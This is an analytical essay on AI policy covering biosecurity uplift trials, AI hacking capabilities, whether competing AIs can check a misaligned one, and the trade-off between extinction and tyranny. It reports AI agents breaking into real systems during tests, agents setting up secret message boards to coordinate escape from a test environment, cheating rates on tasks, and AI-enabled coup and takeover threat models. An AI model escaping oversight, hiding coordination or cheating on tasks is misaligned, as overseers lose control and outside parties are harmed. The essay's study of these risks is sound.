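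This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters and specialists had also expected more successes. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, they predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it.

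Mistakes by the models explain part of the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the participants' notebooks and chats in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). Of the 77 people with AI, only 29 began the hands-on part of one difficult task with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people. A novice with a current model might therefore do considerably better, but confirming this would take a new trial.

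Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that also contributed to the reanalysis and to the study by Zhang and colleagues. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. AISI said it hoped to release more of those results.

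The developers' own trials are mostly too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published studies. In 2025 Anthropic tested eight people in a laboratory and found no evidence that AI helped, while another trial found a 2.53-fold benefit from its Claude Opus 4. In November 2026 the developer Reflection used such a trial to help judge the marginal risk of releasing its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial cannot rule out an effect because, as Reflection acknowledges, the sample was small, with a significant outlier, and the result was not statistically significant.

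Together, the studies suggest that AI has made biological work much easier to plan but, as of mid-2025, had not made it much easier to carry out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reaches much the same conclusion. None of the trials measures the chance of a catastrophe, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid detection and want to kill people. They also provide little evidence about people with some training, who by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning might gain the most. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a co-author of the Massachusetts trial, recommends running rigorous trials every six months and advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Building safeguards early is sensible because the models tested are old by the time a trial is published, but it means restricting models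 on incomplete evidence.

### Software flaws and patches

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both use the discovery of a flaw, but once a defender fixes it, attackers can no longer exploit it. In biology, knowing about a dangerous virus doesn't make anyone immune to it. Project Glasswing relied on this difference when it gave selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview.

It is uncertain how much the defenders gained from that model in particular. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them. Defenders mainly need to discover flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. An exploit does help a defender see which flaws are urgent, but Epoch AI's finding suggests that the restriction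 did more to keep a new capability from attackers than to give one to defenders. The participants might have found some of their 10,000 vulnerabilities with older models.

AI models have since quickly become better at attacking networks. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. That network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

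The test measured how strong an attacker has become, but it doesn't show that attackers are winning, because no security team was watching the network. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. To compare attack with defense, AISI would have to give an equally capable model to the people running the network and let them prepare. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

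They may not have long. In a separate study, AISI estimated that leading open models lag by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag holds steady, anyone will be able to download a model with abilities like these by the summer of 2027.

### Who benefits from a head start

Giving chosen defenders a head start helps everyone to the extent that everyone uses the same software. A fix to a common web browser reaches a small clinic as well as a large bank, but it doesn't protect software that an organization wrote for itself or old equipment that nobody updates. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so an organization that updates late may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

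*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about organizations that are slow to invest in security. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result favors the defender when both sides invest heavily, but the attacker gains if only the attacker invests. This is a problem for both camps, because Project Glasswing did not include most such organizations, and a free open model won't help them much if they employ nobody who can use it. Their protection usually comes from a large supplier that updates their systems automatically, and that arrangement also concentrates power.

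Capable defenders who weren't approved for access have a better complaint. When a closed model refused to help Hugging Face respond to its breach, the company would have had to work without AI help if no strong open model had existed. Public criteria for access and a right to apply would address part of this complaint, but approving more users would also give access to more people who might misuse the model.

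### Developing defensive technology

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed shifting the balance toward defense by deliberately speeding up technologies that favor it. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defense, decentralization and democracy. Better defenses would reduce the danger of misuse. They would also weaken the case for concentrating power, because people who can protect themselves easily have less need of a strong central power to protect them.

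In biology, his examples include cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks. These weaken Amodei's comparison with Operation Warp Speed. Vaccine developers usually have to wait until a virus is known, but clean air protects against airborne viruses that nobody has seen yet, so governments can install air-cleaning equipment years ahead. They may not do so, since most did not make it a priority even after COVID-19.

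The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives a reason to doubt that defense can always keep up. He asks whether science will discover "recipes for ruin", instructions simple and cheap enough to follow that a small group could do catastrophic damage. The danger of such a recipe depends partly on which defenses already exist, so the order in which people develop technologies matters, as Buterin says. But Nielsen thinks some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against under any conditions, and for those the only protection may be to suppress the research that leads to them. He knows of no such recipe today. Defensive work can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools for detecting software vulnerabilities.

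*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking which side has the advantage is not very useful, since the goal is to help defense either way. That is good advice for deciding what to fund, but someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights still needs to estimate which side would gain more.

Amodei would get that estimate by testing models rigorously before release. This is better than assuming an answer, but existing tests mostly measure what a model can do for an attacker. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the biology trials did not ask anyone to stop an outbreak. No laboratory test can show what thousands of hospitals and software maintainers would do with a model over several years. A regulator that relied on such tests would tend to see the harm from release more clearly than the benefit.

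Buterin also accepts that defense may need more time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he favored liability rules but said he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if something stronger proved necessary. Industrial-scale AI chips would need regular authorization from international bodies, which could approve all of them or none. So nobody could exempt themselves from the pause while holding back everyone else, as they might under a licensing scheme.

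### When restriction follows

Restricting a capability that favors attackers is justified only if the restriction keeps it from them for long enough to matter. Even then, society could allow release instead if there were time to build adequate defenses before attackers used the capability.

In cybersecurity, restricting access to a model holds attackers back for months, and defenders can fix a lot of software in that time. This supports giving defenders a short head start, then widening access in stages as the fixes spread. It is a poor argument for keeping the model closed indefinitely, because attackers will soon have something similar and the defenders who were left out will need the model too. Organizations that can't update their systems will be exposed under either policy unless somebody pays to replace their equipment.

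Advocates can argue more convincingly that attack has the advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, even though the laboratory trials have not shown that current models make a biological attack easy. But restrictions on AI may not last any longer in biology than in cybersecurity, and a few months would help little with vaccines and ventilation, which take years to put in place. To gain years, governments would need something like the international ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, or controls on something other than AI.

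One such control is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, and it gives nobody control over AI. But it needs strengthening, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at evading it.

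## Whether many competing AIs protect against a misaligned one

Arguments about misuse assume that an AI system does what its user asks, so the danger depends on who the users are. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, so restricting it to a few trusted people doesn't help much if they can't control it. Critics think the best protection is many other AIs of similar strength, which would check a misaligned one as rival powers check each other.

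### The case for a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out this view on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which makes balance of power "the foundation of safety". In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, an interview from the same day, he said centralization worried him more than any specific risk other people talk about.

Zuckerberg's main example is an AI lawyer far more able than any human. He argues that if only one person had such a lawyer, they would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same is true of hacking and business. He would therefore give each person an AI agent that shares their goals. He also wants several frontier developers whose models have different values, so that the models can check one another. He thinks the most dangerous thing a developer could do is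 train a powerful model and keep it to itself, because no other system could then check it.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a more combative version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He expected many groups to improve AI gradually, and some to build systems that people can control. If another group's system went rogue, the controllable systems would counter it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He said a propaganda bot, for example, would never reach a voter, because the voter's own AI assistant would be at least as clever and would treat the message as spam. Fridman objected that with nuclear weapons it mattered a great deal who got them first. LeCun replied that AI would progress continuously, with no single breakthrough to reach first.

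The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, whose family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt, says in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam 2026) that he wants developers to test one another's models. He thinks several competing closed developers are much safer than one, and that open weights add further protection. His earlier essay, *Two AI futures to choose from*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers a "singleton", a single dominant AI. He argues that the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

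This view is attractive because it doesn't require anybody to get alignment exactly right. Some AIs can be misaligned as long as aligned systems have most of the world's AI capability and no system gets so far ahead that the others can't stop it.

Zuckerberg admits that the second condition might fail. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he writes, one of them might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If the others did not improve, a system with 1% of the world's computing power would then outmatch the other 99%. He suggests that several developers might reach this stage at about the same time, and wants those who share his aims to devote most of their computing power to people's goals. But he writes that a developer who holds back on self-improvement will fall behind. His balance of power therefore depends on rivals showing restraint even though it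 would put them at a disadvantage, which is why safety advocates want governments to require it.

### The advocates' reply

Advocates answer with some combination of five claims:

1. Nobody yet knows how to align very capable AI systems reliably.
2. Building more systems by the same methods doesn't supply the missing knowledge.
3. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models will tend to have similar faults.
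4. Competition leaves each developer less time for safety work.
5. Misaligned AIs might cooperate with one another against people.

Senior researchers at the leading companies agree that alignment is unsolved. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, which Reece (2026) quotes in *Alignment and distrust*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explains that training rewards good behavior in situations the trainers set up. As a system becomes more capable, it meets situations less and less like those, and the values it learned may not carry over. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

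Hubinger isn't especially gloomy about existing models. Writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he judged most of that year's language models to be "pretty well aligned". His worry is about future systems. LeCun thinks developers will correct their mistakes as they go, much as engineers made jet engines reliable over decades of refinement. That works for failures that leave people able to try again. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, complains that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm that "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as the column discloses.)

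Zuckerberg also argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use them, developers must by definition have solved alignment. This is the weakest step in his essay, because people learn to trust an agent from how it behaves in ordinary life, while Pachocki is concerned about situations unlike any the system has encountered before.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, asked what makes Meta think that anyone could control something exponentially smarter (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Giving everyone a copy of an uncontrollable system does not make it controllable. The critics can accept this and still argue that having many AIs is a way to survive failures of alignment, just as a second engine lets an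 airliner survive the failure of the first. But two engines are much safer than one because they rarely fail together, and contaminated fuel can stop both. Similarly, having many AIs would not protect against a flaw they all shared.

Frontier models may share faults because their developers use similar architectures, train on much of the same text, and hire one another's staff. Some developers also use distillation, training their models on a rival model's outputs, which may pass on its faults. Zuckerberg defends this practice, although it works against the variety of values he wants. A billion personal agents running on one Meta model would all have that model's flaws, even if they served different users. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* adds that when similar AIs all fail in the same way, they look from the outside as if they had checked one another's work and agreed. Naam's proposal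 to have AIs check one another would be least reliable in that case.

### Ten systems with one fault or ten

Suppose that ten developers each build a system, and each system has a 0.2 probability of being misaligned. If the faults are independent, the probability that exactly k systems are misaligned is C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k systems out of ten. The probability that most are misaligned is the sum of these values from k = 6 to k = 10. If all the faults instead come from one shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that all ten developers use, either all ten systems are misaligned or none are.

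| | Independent faults | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system misaligned | 89% | 20% |
| Six or more misaligned | 0.6% | 20% |

The shared cause makes a misaligned majority about 31 times as likely. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between the two columns, but even a small chance of a shared fault undermines the critics' argument. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault that affects all ten systems, and enough independent faults to bring each system's total chance of misalignment to 20%. The chance of a misaligned majority is then about 5%, eight times the figure for fully independent faults.

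Independence alone isn't enough to support the critics' argument, either. It makes a misaligned majority very unlikely, but at least one misaligned system among the ten very likely, and the others then have to contain it.

The ten systems are safer than a single developer's one system only if they stop a misaligned system roughly nine times out of ten. This assumes that every system, including the single developer's, has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned system with no rival always causes a catastrophe. If the other systems contain a misaligned one with probability d, then each of the ten causes a catastrophe with probability 0.2 × (1 − d). The total risk is 1 − (1 − 0.2 × (1 − d))^10, which equals the single developer's 20% when d is about 0.89.

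Nobody knows d. It would be high if LeCun is right that AI progress stays gradual and countermeasures keep up, and low if a single system could release a pathogen before the others reacted or could improve itself as fast as Zuckerberg fears. Naam accepts the point in principle. He said he would change his mind about plural AI if he came to believe that one model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk", though he doesn't believe that now. Someone who does believe it should expect each additional independent system to increase the risk.

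### Break-ins and cheating rates in 2026

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and similar reports about other companies' models soon followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. When models from four competing developers do much the same thing within a few months, it is natural to suspect a shared fault.

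In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun says the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and instead blames "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. Anthropic's account partly supports him. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

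Even if LeCun is right, his point doesn't support the case for a balance of power among AIs. If several leading developers build leaky test environments, their failures are still linked because their engineers share the same habits. Those habits are at least easier to correct than a model's values.

The best evidence that models really differ comes from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models with the same faults to the same degree would not differ this much. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so two models from one developer cover most of the range. This suggests that how a developer trains a particular model matters at least as much as the number of developers.

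Cheating rates also can't show whether faults are independent, because they measure how often each model fails, not how often different models fail together. Two models that each cheat in 10% of cases would both cheat in 1% of cases if their faults were independent, but in 10% if they always cheated in the same cases. A researcher would have to compare the models scenario by scenario to see how often they cheat together. The break-ins show several models failing in a similar way, but without a count of the tests in which models stayed inside, nobody can tell how closely the failures are connected.

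Neither kind of evidence shows much about containment, because nobody set one AI to stop another. The closest test was Hugging Face's response to its breach, when it used GLM-5.2, an open model from a different developer. Zuckerberg cites the company's use of open models, which is fair because it is a small example of one AI helping people deal with damage done by another. But the defenders responded after the break-in, and stopping a system that had planned for their response would be much harder.

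### AIs that cooperate, and economies that drift

Rivalry between powers doesn't always protect third parties. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland. Misaligned AIs with quite different aims might likewise find it easier to make a deal with each other than to defend people.

There is already some evidence that AI agents cooperate against their developer's wishes. According to Platformer, the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from the test environment. OpenAI found and deleted the boards, but the agents set them up again. These agents all belonged to one company and were trying to escape the same environment, so the episode is weak evidence about whether Google's AI would side with Anthropic's. It is more worrying for a plan in which billions of agents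 come from the same developer. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that making each model well behaved will not be enough once agents collaborate.

Humans could also lose control without any conspiracy. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. In one, companies automate their management and trade mostly with other automated companies, until a "production web" of firms can run without people. Each company stays in business by producing as much as it can. Together, the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

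One objection to Critch's story is that if each company's AI really serves its shareholders, the shareholders would stop it before they ran out of water. Critch answers that a company that holds back loses to one that doesn't. But people sometimes agree on limits in time, as governments did with ozone-damaging chemicals. The story is most plausible if the harm builds up slowly and automated firms have become too complicated for anyone to regulate.

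*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people might lose even the ability to object. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens, and institutions can gradually stop serving human interests even if every AI does what its owner wants. Zuckerberg hopes to prevent this by making individuals more capable, and expects their abilities could grow as fast as automation. If they don't, a personal agent may not give people much bargaining power against institutions with far more computing power.

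Competition may also leave less time for safety work. Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American releases by a month could put the country's leadership at risk. A developer with a two-month lead would lose it by spending an extra two months on safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. Competing developers can still be cautious, however. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its internal work with Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. It released the model about a month later.

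### One developer as a single point of failure

A monopoly would not reliably protect against a misaligned AI either. Taken alone, these last arguments favor one because they treat competition as the problem, and critics accuse safety advocates of wanting exactly that. But a monopoly carries the same risk as the shared-cause column of the table. Its one system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and if it is, no other system can check it. Outsiders would also be less likely to notice the fault or to have tried another method that avoids it.

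Some people concerned about AI risk come close to favoring a single leader. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticizes a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open as an option. Under this plan, the more responsible companies would race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as an openly domineering plan for technological supremacy, because both rely on "we are the good guys". The plan works only if the leader has good intentions and solves alignment before its lead runs out.

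The better answer is to require safety work from every developer capable of building a dangerous system. If such work cut each system's chance of being misaligned from 20% to 2%, the chance that at least one of ten independent systems is misaligned would fall from 89% to 18%. That is slightly lower than the 20% risk from a single system built without the safety work, and the other systems could help contain a misaligned one. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, describes a similar aim as a narrow path between concentrated power and chaos, with power matched by responsibility "at every scale".

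Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar position. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary but cannot manage the danger alone, so governments need to coordinate internationally to enforce formal safety bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that he also wanted enforceable agreements, with checks built into the hardware. He fears that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything, and he wants democratic processes to decide those systems' values. OpenAI has not always followed Pachocki's advice. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

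The 2% figure assumes that somebody knows which safety work would achieve it, but the advocates themselves start from the premise that nobody yet does for the most capable systems. Until somebody does, a rule can require developers to look for faults and hold back a model that fails, but it can't guarantee that a model that passes is aligned. If a regulator made every developer use the same alignment method or pass the same test, the rule could even create a shared fault, because a mistake in that method or test would affect all of them. Naam's suggestion would help here, because a rule could require several independent teams to examine each model, using AIs from different developers.

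## Extinction, tyranny and which can be undone

A rule that makes catastrophe less likely could also make abuse of power more likely, and someone then has to weigh the two risks. One argument for putting catastrophe first is that extinction, the worst catastrophe, is permanent, while people have outlived or overthrown many tyrants. On this view, a society that is unsure which danger it faces should guard against extinction first, because it can still correct a mistake about power afterwards.

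### Why extinction is different

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this thought in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so killing the last 1% would also prevent every life that might have followed.

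Nick Bostrom turned this into a guide for policy in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He also gave a reason that doesn't rest on counting future lives. He argued that people don't yet know what the best future would be like, so they should keep the ability to find out and change course, which extinction would destroy completely.

But Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including the survival of civilization in a hopelessly flawed form. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also includes an "unrecoverable dystopia", "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to an EA Forum entry, Ord's category covers dystopias that nobody wants, that only some people force on the rest, and that most people want. So two of the writers whom advocates cite most often on extinction put permanent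 tyranny in the same class, and the asymmetry between extinction and tyranny holds only if the tyranny ends.

Parfit's comparison also limits what advocates can claim about misuse. A cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid would leave people who could rebuild, and most engineered pandemics very probably would too. By Parfit's standard these disasters are recoverable, so a rule that prevents them has no special priority over one that prevents a recoverable tyranny. The death tolls are also comparable. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in less than a century.

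### How much risk of tyranny is worth taking

Suppose that a rule lowers the probability of extinction by ΔE and raises the probability of a worldwide tyranny by ΔT. Let L_E and L_T be the losses if each of them happens. On these two counts alone, the rule is worth having if

ΔE × L_E > ΔT × L_T

The ratio L_E / L_T is an exchange rate between the two risks. If it is 100, people should accept up to 100 extra percentage points of tyranny risk for each percentage point they take off extinction risk.

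How bad tyranny is compared with extinction depends mainly on how long the tyranny would last. If it ends with probability r each year, it lasts 1/r years on average. Assume that humanity would otherwise have a million good years ahead, that a year of tyranny is worth nothing, and that good years resume once the tyranny falls.

| Yearly chance that the tyranny ends (r) | Good years lost, on average | Exchange rate |
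|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | about 630,000 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

(The third row falls short of 1/r because the million years often run out before the tyranny does.)

With r at 1%, the case for putting extinction first is suspiciously strong. It would justify accepting a guaranteed century of worldwide tyranny to cut the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, a trade few people would make. The exchange rate is so high almost entirely because the calculation includes the million years. Someone who counts only the next 50 years gets a rate of about 1.3 at the same r. So the argument is very strong for people who give full weight to the distant future, but weak for those who care mainly about people alive today.

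The table also counts a year of tyranny as neither good nor bad. Most people in most historical tyrannies presumably had lives worth living, which favors the advocates. But a regime could make life worse than not existing. If each year under it were as bad as a good year is good, a permanent tyranny would lose twice as much value as extinction. People who give priority to preventing suffering think a future of lasting misery would be worse than no future, so when r is near zero they would guard against tyranny first.

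The philosopher William MacAskill gives a reason to take this possibility seriously in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks the people most likely to make themselves dictators of the world are disproportionately sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so they would be more likely than an average person to do something like torture their enemies for entertainment.

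MacAskill also doubts that extinction is quite as final as Parfit's comparison implies. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If those civilizations would be as good as a human one, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears. A permanent tyranny would probably prevent such civilizations from replacing it, so by these figures it would be four times as bad as extinction. These estimates are extremely speculative, but so is the million-year future that makes extinction look so much worse than anything else.

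They also don't apply to a misaligned AI that kills everyone, because MacAskill expects such an AI to build a civilization of its own. The choice is then between two kinds of permanent ruler. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that the human could plausibly be worse, since future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, although heavier training for economic output could make them less nice. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that earlier discussions had reached the opposite view, that a human takeover is probably better in expectation. The break-ins of 2026 are a reason not to rely too heavily on the good behavior of AI models. Still, an advocate who wants to use the asymmetry against misaligned AI has to argue that the AI's civilization would be worse than the dictator's, not just that extinction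 is permanent.

Most critics of AI regulation fear something milder than a world dictator. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi criticize Bostrom's advice to concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe, which they think makes sense only if most futures are either close to the best possible or close to worthless. They think values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become fixed this century. Suppose a few companies gained a permanent hold on the economy and made every later year 10% worse. By the table's accounting, the loss would be 100,000 good years, as much as from a thousand tyrannies of a century each, though nobody would call it an existential catastrophe.

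### Whether a tyranny would end

History suggests r is fairly high. Hitler ruled for 12 years, Stalin for about 25 and Mao for 27, and repression eased greatly after Stalin and Mao died. Three endings in 64 years give an r of nearly 5%. North Korea's regime has survived since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son. Adding its 78 years lowers r to about 2%, at which tyranny would still last 50 years on average.

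The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether these regimes fell through bad luck or for reasons that would apply to any totalitarian state. In extracts from his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, which he posted on Econlib (2005), he argues that such a regime's hardest problem is succession. After a founder dies, the next leaders may not believe in the system. Shielding them from foreign ideas would keep them loyal, but a country that cuts itself off falls dangerously behind its rivals. North Korea fits this account, since it kept its dynasty and became far poorer than South Korea.

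A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so Caplan thought the great political danger was movement toward one. He thought the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the problem of succession. Further extracts on Econlib (2008) give his estimate, which he admitted involved guesswork, of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become an excuse for one, and told people who want countries to unite against global threats to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

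Caplan wrote long before capable AI models existed. MacAskill's essay for Forethought, which draws on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, might solve the succession problem. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a fixed constitution and put it in charge of robot soldiers and police. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, and whenever the working copies changed through learning, it could reload the original to check that they were still loyal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. A ruler might also survive as a digital copy. If Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and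 the police with versions of himself.

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for such cooperation, because a leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines. They worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties built in during training, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful models. Each would make it easier to seize power, and loyal machines would also make it easier to keep.

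Rival countries might not bring such a regime down either. Caplan expected foreign competition to weaken a totalitarian state, but MacAskill points out that defending territory could become much easier than attacking it. Each government could then entrench itself within its own borders, and regimes would no longer fall to conquest.

The process could begin before the technology is ready. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe a regime that uses each period in power to make the next one safer. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of surviving its first ten years, uses them to get a 90% chance of surviving the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. It has a 53% chance of lasting 630 years. A government with a constant 10% chance of falling each decade would have about a 0.1% chance of lasting that long. The first government is certain to fall eventually, but its average lifetime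 is infinite because each period it survives is twice as long as the one before. An r taken from 20th-century regimes would be little help in predicting how long it would last.

The strongest of these methods require somebody to have solved alignment. A dictator who can't make an AGI enforce a constitution reliably for even ten years can't use one to preserve a regime for a thousand, and may lose control of it. While nobody can align very capable systems, the main danger is a misaligned AI, and a would-be tyrant has no dependable machine army. If safety research succeeds, extinction becomes less likely and permanent tyranny more feasible. A safety advocate who expects the research to work should therefore worry more about who controls the resulting systems.

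The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so permanent lock-in is not really at stake. The point is fair, but it would give little comfort to anyone living under the regime. Hanson's more useful objection is to MacAskill's remedy, which is to create a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, so that values don't become fixed too early. People who fear lock-in can end up asking for the kind of institution that might cause it.

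AI could also push r up. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* expects that a president or prime minister could use AI to consolidate power faster, but that other people could use it to watch and respond. It is pessimistic about reform because democracies rarely adopt even modest improvements to how they govern themselves. Nobody can say which effect will be larger. The work since 2025 does establish that the reassuring assumption of r = 1% needs an argument, and that the fall of the Soviet Union is not enough to justify it.

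### Testing rules and a single controlled project

Requiring outside tests before release would probably change the risks of extinction and tyranny only slightly. The comparison is no easier, because the inequality depends on the ratio between the two changes, not their size. Hypothetically, a testing rule might lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raise the risk of a worldwide tyranny by 0.05, while a single government-controlled project that stops everyone else from building frontier AI might lower the risk of extinction by two points and raise the risk of tyranny by ten.

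The testing rule passes if the exchange rate is above 0.5, and the project passes if it is above 5. If r is 1% or even 0.01%, both pass easily. If the tyranny is permanent and exactly as bad as extinction, the testing rule passes and the project fails. If permanent tyranny is three times as bad as extinction, both fail.

I made these figures up to show the arithmetic, and no one has measured the real ones for any proposal.

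Changing r alone can reverse the conclusion, so whoever chooses its value has a good deal of power over the result. *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the field of existential risk, argues that such judgments rest on contestable assumptions and that the public should have a say in them.

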